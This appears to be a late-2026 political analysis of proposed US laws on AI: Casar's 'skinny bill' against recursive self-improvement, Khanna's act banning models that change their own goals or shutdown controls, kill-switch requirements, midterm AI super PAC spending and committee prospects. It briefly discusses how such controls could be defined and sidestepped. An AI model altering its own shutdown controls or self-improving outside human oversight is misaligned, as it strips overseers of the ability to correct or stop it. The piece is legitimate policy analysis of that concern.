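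Chuck Schumer wants to be majority leader again, but Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is running against him and has made AI part of his campaign. Van Hollen promised to bring bipartisan AI bills to a vote and set up a joint committee on AI, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He wants independent evaluators to examine the leading companies, and he wants developers to be liable for the harm their products cause. He also wants tighter export controls and closer oversight of the industry's financing. Giella's account of the plan mentions no ban or pause.

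Democrats don't appear to have announced their committee chairs by early December, but they usually promote by seniority, which would give Senate Commerce to Maria Cantwell of Washington. In 2024 she sponsored a bill on voluntary AI standards with Todd Young, so she seems more likely to favor testing and standards than a ban. The top Democrats on Judiciary and Homeland Security, the other two Senate committees that might handle the bill, are retiring. Sheldon Whitehouse is next in line at Judiciary. Maggie Hassan is next at Homeland Security, followed by Richard Blumenthal, who wrote S. 2938 with Josh Hawley. In the House, Energy and Commerce would normally go to Frank Pallone and Judiciary to Jamie Raskin.

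Sanders is in line to chair the committee on health, education and labor, as he did from 2023 to early 2025. The committee wouldn't normally handle his bill, but it could investigate AI and jobs. In 2023 he got Howard Schultz of Starbucks to testify by threatening a subpoena, and he could try the same with Sam Altman.

Subpoena power may be the most useful thing Democrats gain, because Trump can't veto a subpoena. When Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic in August for information about their security failures, they were in the minority and couldn't compel an answer. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena that information. They could also seek the evidence on AI-driven research that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment.

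Democrats plan many AI and data center bills once they take control of Congress (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Jeffries had already said in September that lawmakers must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Sanders and Casar will therefore have more sympathetic colleagues, but also more competition for floor time. The administration will strongly oppose new regulation (McQue, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

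### Did AI affect the vote?

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the midterms and got little for it. Their super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

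Before the general election, the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that $21.3 million of that, about 42%, went into Alex Bores's primary in New York. Public First supported Bores and outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the cause.

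The networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and took this as a sign that they knew how unpopular AI had become. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

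The midterm results don't establish that AI money hurt the candidates it supported, though Public First called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 percentage points, so most Republicans in close races were going to lose regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Republicans whom Public First supported mostly lost too. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries together, but more than two-thirds of that was crypto money, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

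The ballot measures are better evidence because voters decided directly on AI's infrastructure. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of the 41 measures. That should encourage anyone who wants to campaign against the industry, though it is weaker evidence of voters' views on superintelligence.

The industry's poor results may matter more to Congress than the reasons for them. White argues that the crypto super PACs were influential mainly because lawmakers feared them, and that they are now less influential. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Altman himself said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the network can raise more money, and a Democrat worried about a primary will remember what happened to Bores.

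### Casar's "skinny bill"

Three days after the election, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. The day before, METR had published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Reason, he said in an interview released on 11 November on the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even win Republican support. In the passage Reason links to, he said RSI could not continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation".

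That condition is a significant change from the September bill, which would permanently ban systems that can automate AI research. The skinny bill would apparently stop recursive self-improvement (RSI) only until someone judged it safe. That makes the skinny bill closer to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Steve Bannon signed.

Casar has not published the new bill's text. Judging by his description, it would keep a version of the first precursor characteristic, automating or greatly accelerating AI research. It would presumably drop the permanent ban on superintelligence, most of the other precursor characteristics, the pause based on computing, and the new department with its charters. That would remove conservatives' main objection. People could keep their chatbots, and there would be no dispute over whether bluffing at poker counts as a dangerous capability.

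The skinny bill would still let a company build superintelligence as long as people did enough of the research. If RSI is the most likely route, as many people who fear superintelligence expect, the bill would block most of the danger anyway. If ordinary research gets there a few years later, the bill would only have delayed superintelligence, though Congress could use that time to pass something stronger.

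Representative Ro Khanna announced a similar but much larger plan six weeks earlier. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the act would also create the agency, which would license the training and release of leading models, and would put independent auditors inside every leading laboratory. Developers would need extensive liability insurance. Khanna said he based the plan on talks with safety groups, including METR and MIRI. It includes the temporary ban that Casar now wants, but it isn't a skinny bill because it also creates a new regulator.

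### What it would have to define

The September bill, which Casar cites as his model for a ban on RSI, doesn't define RSI. That omission would be much harder to excuse in a bill that dealt only with RSI. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training software is already using AI to build better AI, and Casar presumably doesn't intend to make that punishable by prison.

One option is to ban AI from running the whole research cycle without a person approving each step. The rule is easy to explain, but a company could get around it by paying someone to approve thousands of decisions a day without reading them.

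Congress could also forbid a company from using AI to improve its models at more than, say, twice the old pace. But METR's estimates for Anthropic are above or below that limit, depending on the method.

A third option is to cap the computing power that AI agents may use for experiments they design themselves. This is the most enforceable of the three because an inspector could check it against a company's records. The cap would not cover improvements that need little computing power, such as a new training method, so the bill might need to combine it with the first option.

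The bill would also have to specify who decides when there is "better control". Khanna would give that job to his new agency. If Casar doesn't want a new agency, he could give the job to an existing body such as the Energy Department, which Hawley chose for S. 2938, or require Congress to vote. Casar would also have to decide how much a violator must know. Khanna's bill would punish people who "knowingly" deploy an unauthorized system, according to Stan, and copying that word would answer the complaint that the September bill criminalizes recklessness.

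### Is there any Republican interest?

Press coverage up to early December includes no Republican response to Casar's idea. The main published reply is an article in Reason, in which Del Schlangen used Casar's remarks to attack the September bill.

A few Republicans do support narrower rules. In July, Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). At a hearing two weeks later, Hawley promised another bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their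 AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described him as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

These bills would require companies to test their systems, keep an off switch or pay for damage, while a ban on RSI would require them to give up what may be their fastest way of making progress. That makes the China objection stronger. If American developers returned to their old pace while Chinese developers used AI to double theirs, China would gain a month on the United States every month and close a seven-month gap in seven months. Casar would probably need to answer this objection before winning over a second Republican senator, let alone a fourth.

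His best way to get a ban on RSI past a veto may be to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961 and often uses to pass unrelated measures. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term. But Republicans had helped write that bill. They would have little reason to override a veto for the sake of the ban unless some of them had supported it from the start.

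### Will the full bill return?

Neither Sanders nor Casar appears to have said publicly in late November or early December whether he will reintroduce the September bill. Casar's remarks about the new Congress concern the narrower measure, though he hasn't disavowed the September bill.

The sponsors could easily introduce both the full bill and a pared-down version. Progressives could use the full bill to show voters and presidential candidates what they want, and other members might vote for the pared-down one. The sponsors could also fix the text if they reintroduce it. They have already narrowed the definition of superintelligence once, and could now limit the deception trait or state explicitly that the ban covers the government.

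Running two bills is risky because wavering members could use each as a reason to oppose the other. Some Democrats would say they preferred the narrower bill without ever voting for it, and Republicans would call the narrower bill a first step toward the department Sanders proposed.

### The 2028 candidates

Wu reported in September that progressives want the ban to become a test for Democrats running for president. So far, few likely candidates have come close to supporting it. Khanna, who may run, supports a temporary ban on self-improving AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another possible candidate, has joined Sanders in proposing a halt to data center construction, which would slow AI but not ban any form of it.

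Governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom both acted on AI in September, but Cappelletti did not report that either supports a ban or a pause. Supporting a ban would be awkward for Newsom, who vetoed a much milder bill in 2024.

On the Republican side, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he didn't know whether the United States should pause AI development if AI became dangerous, because China might not pause.
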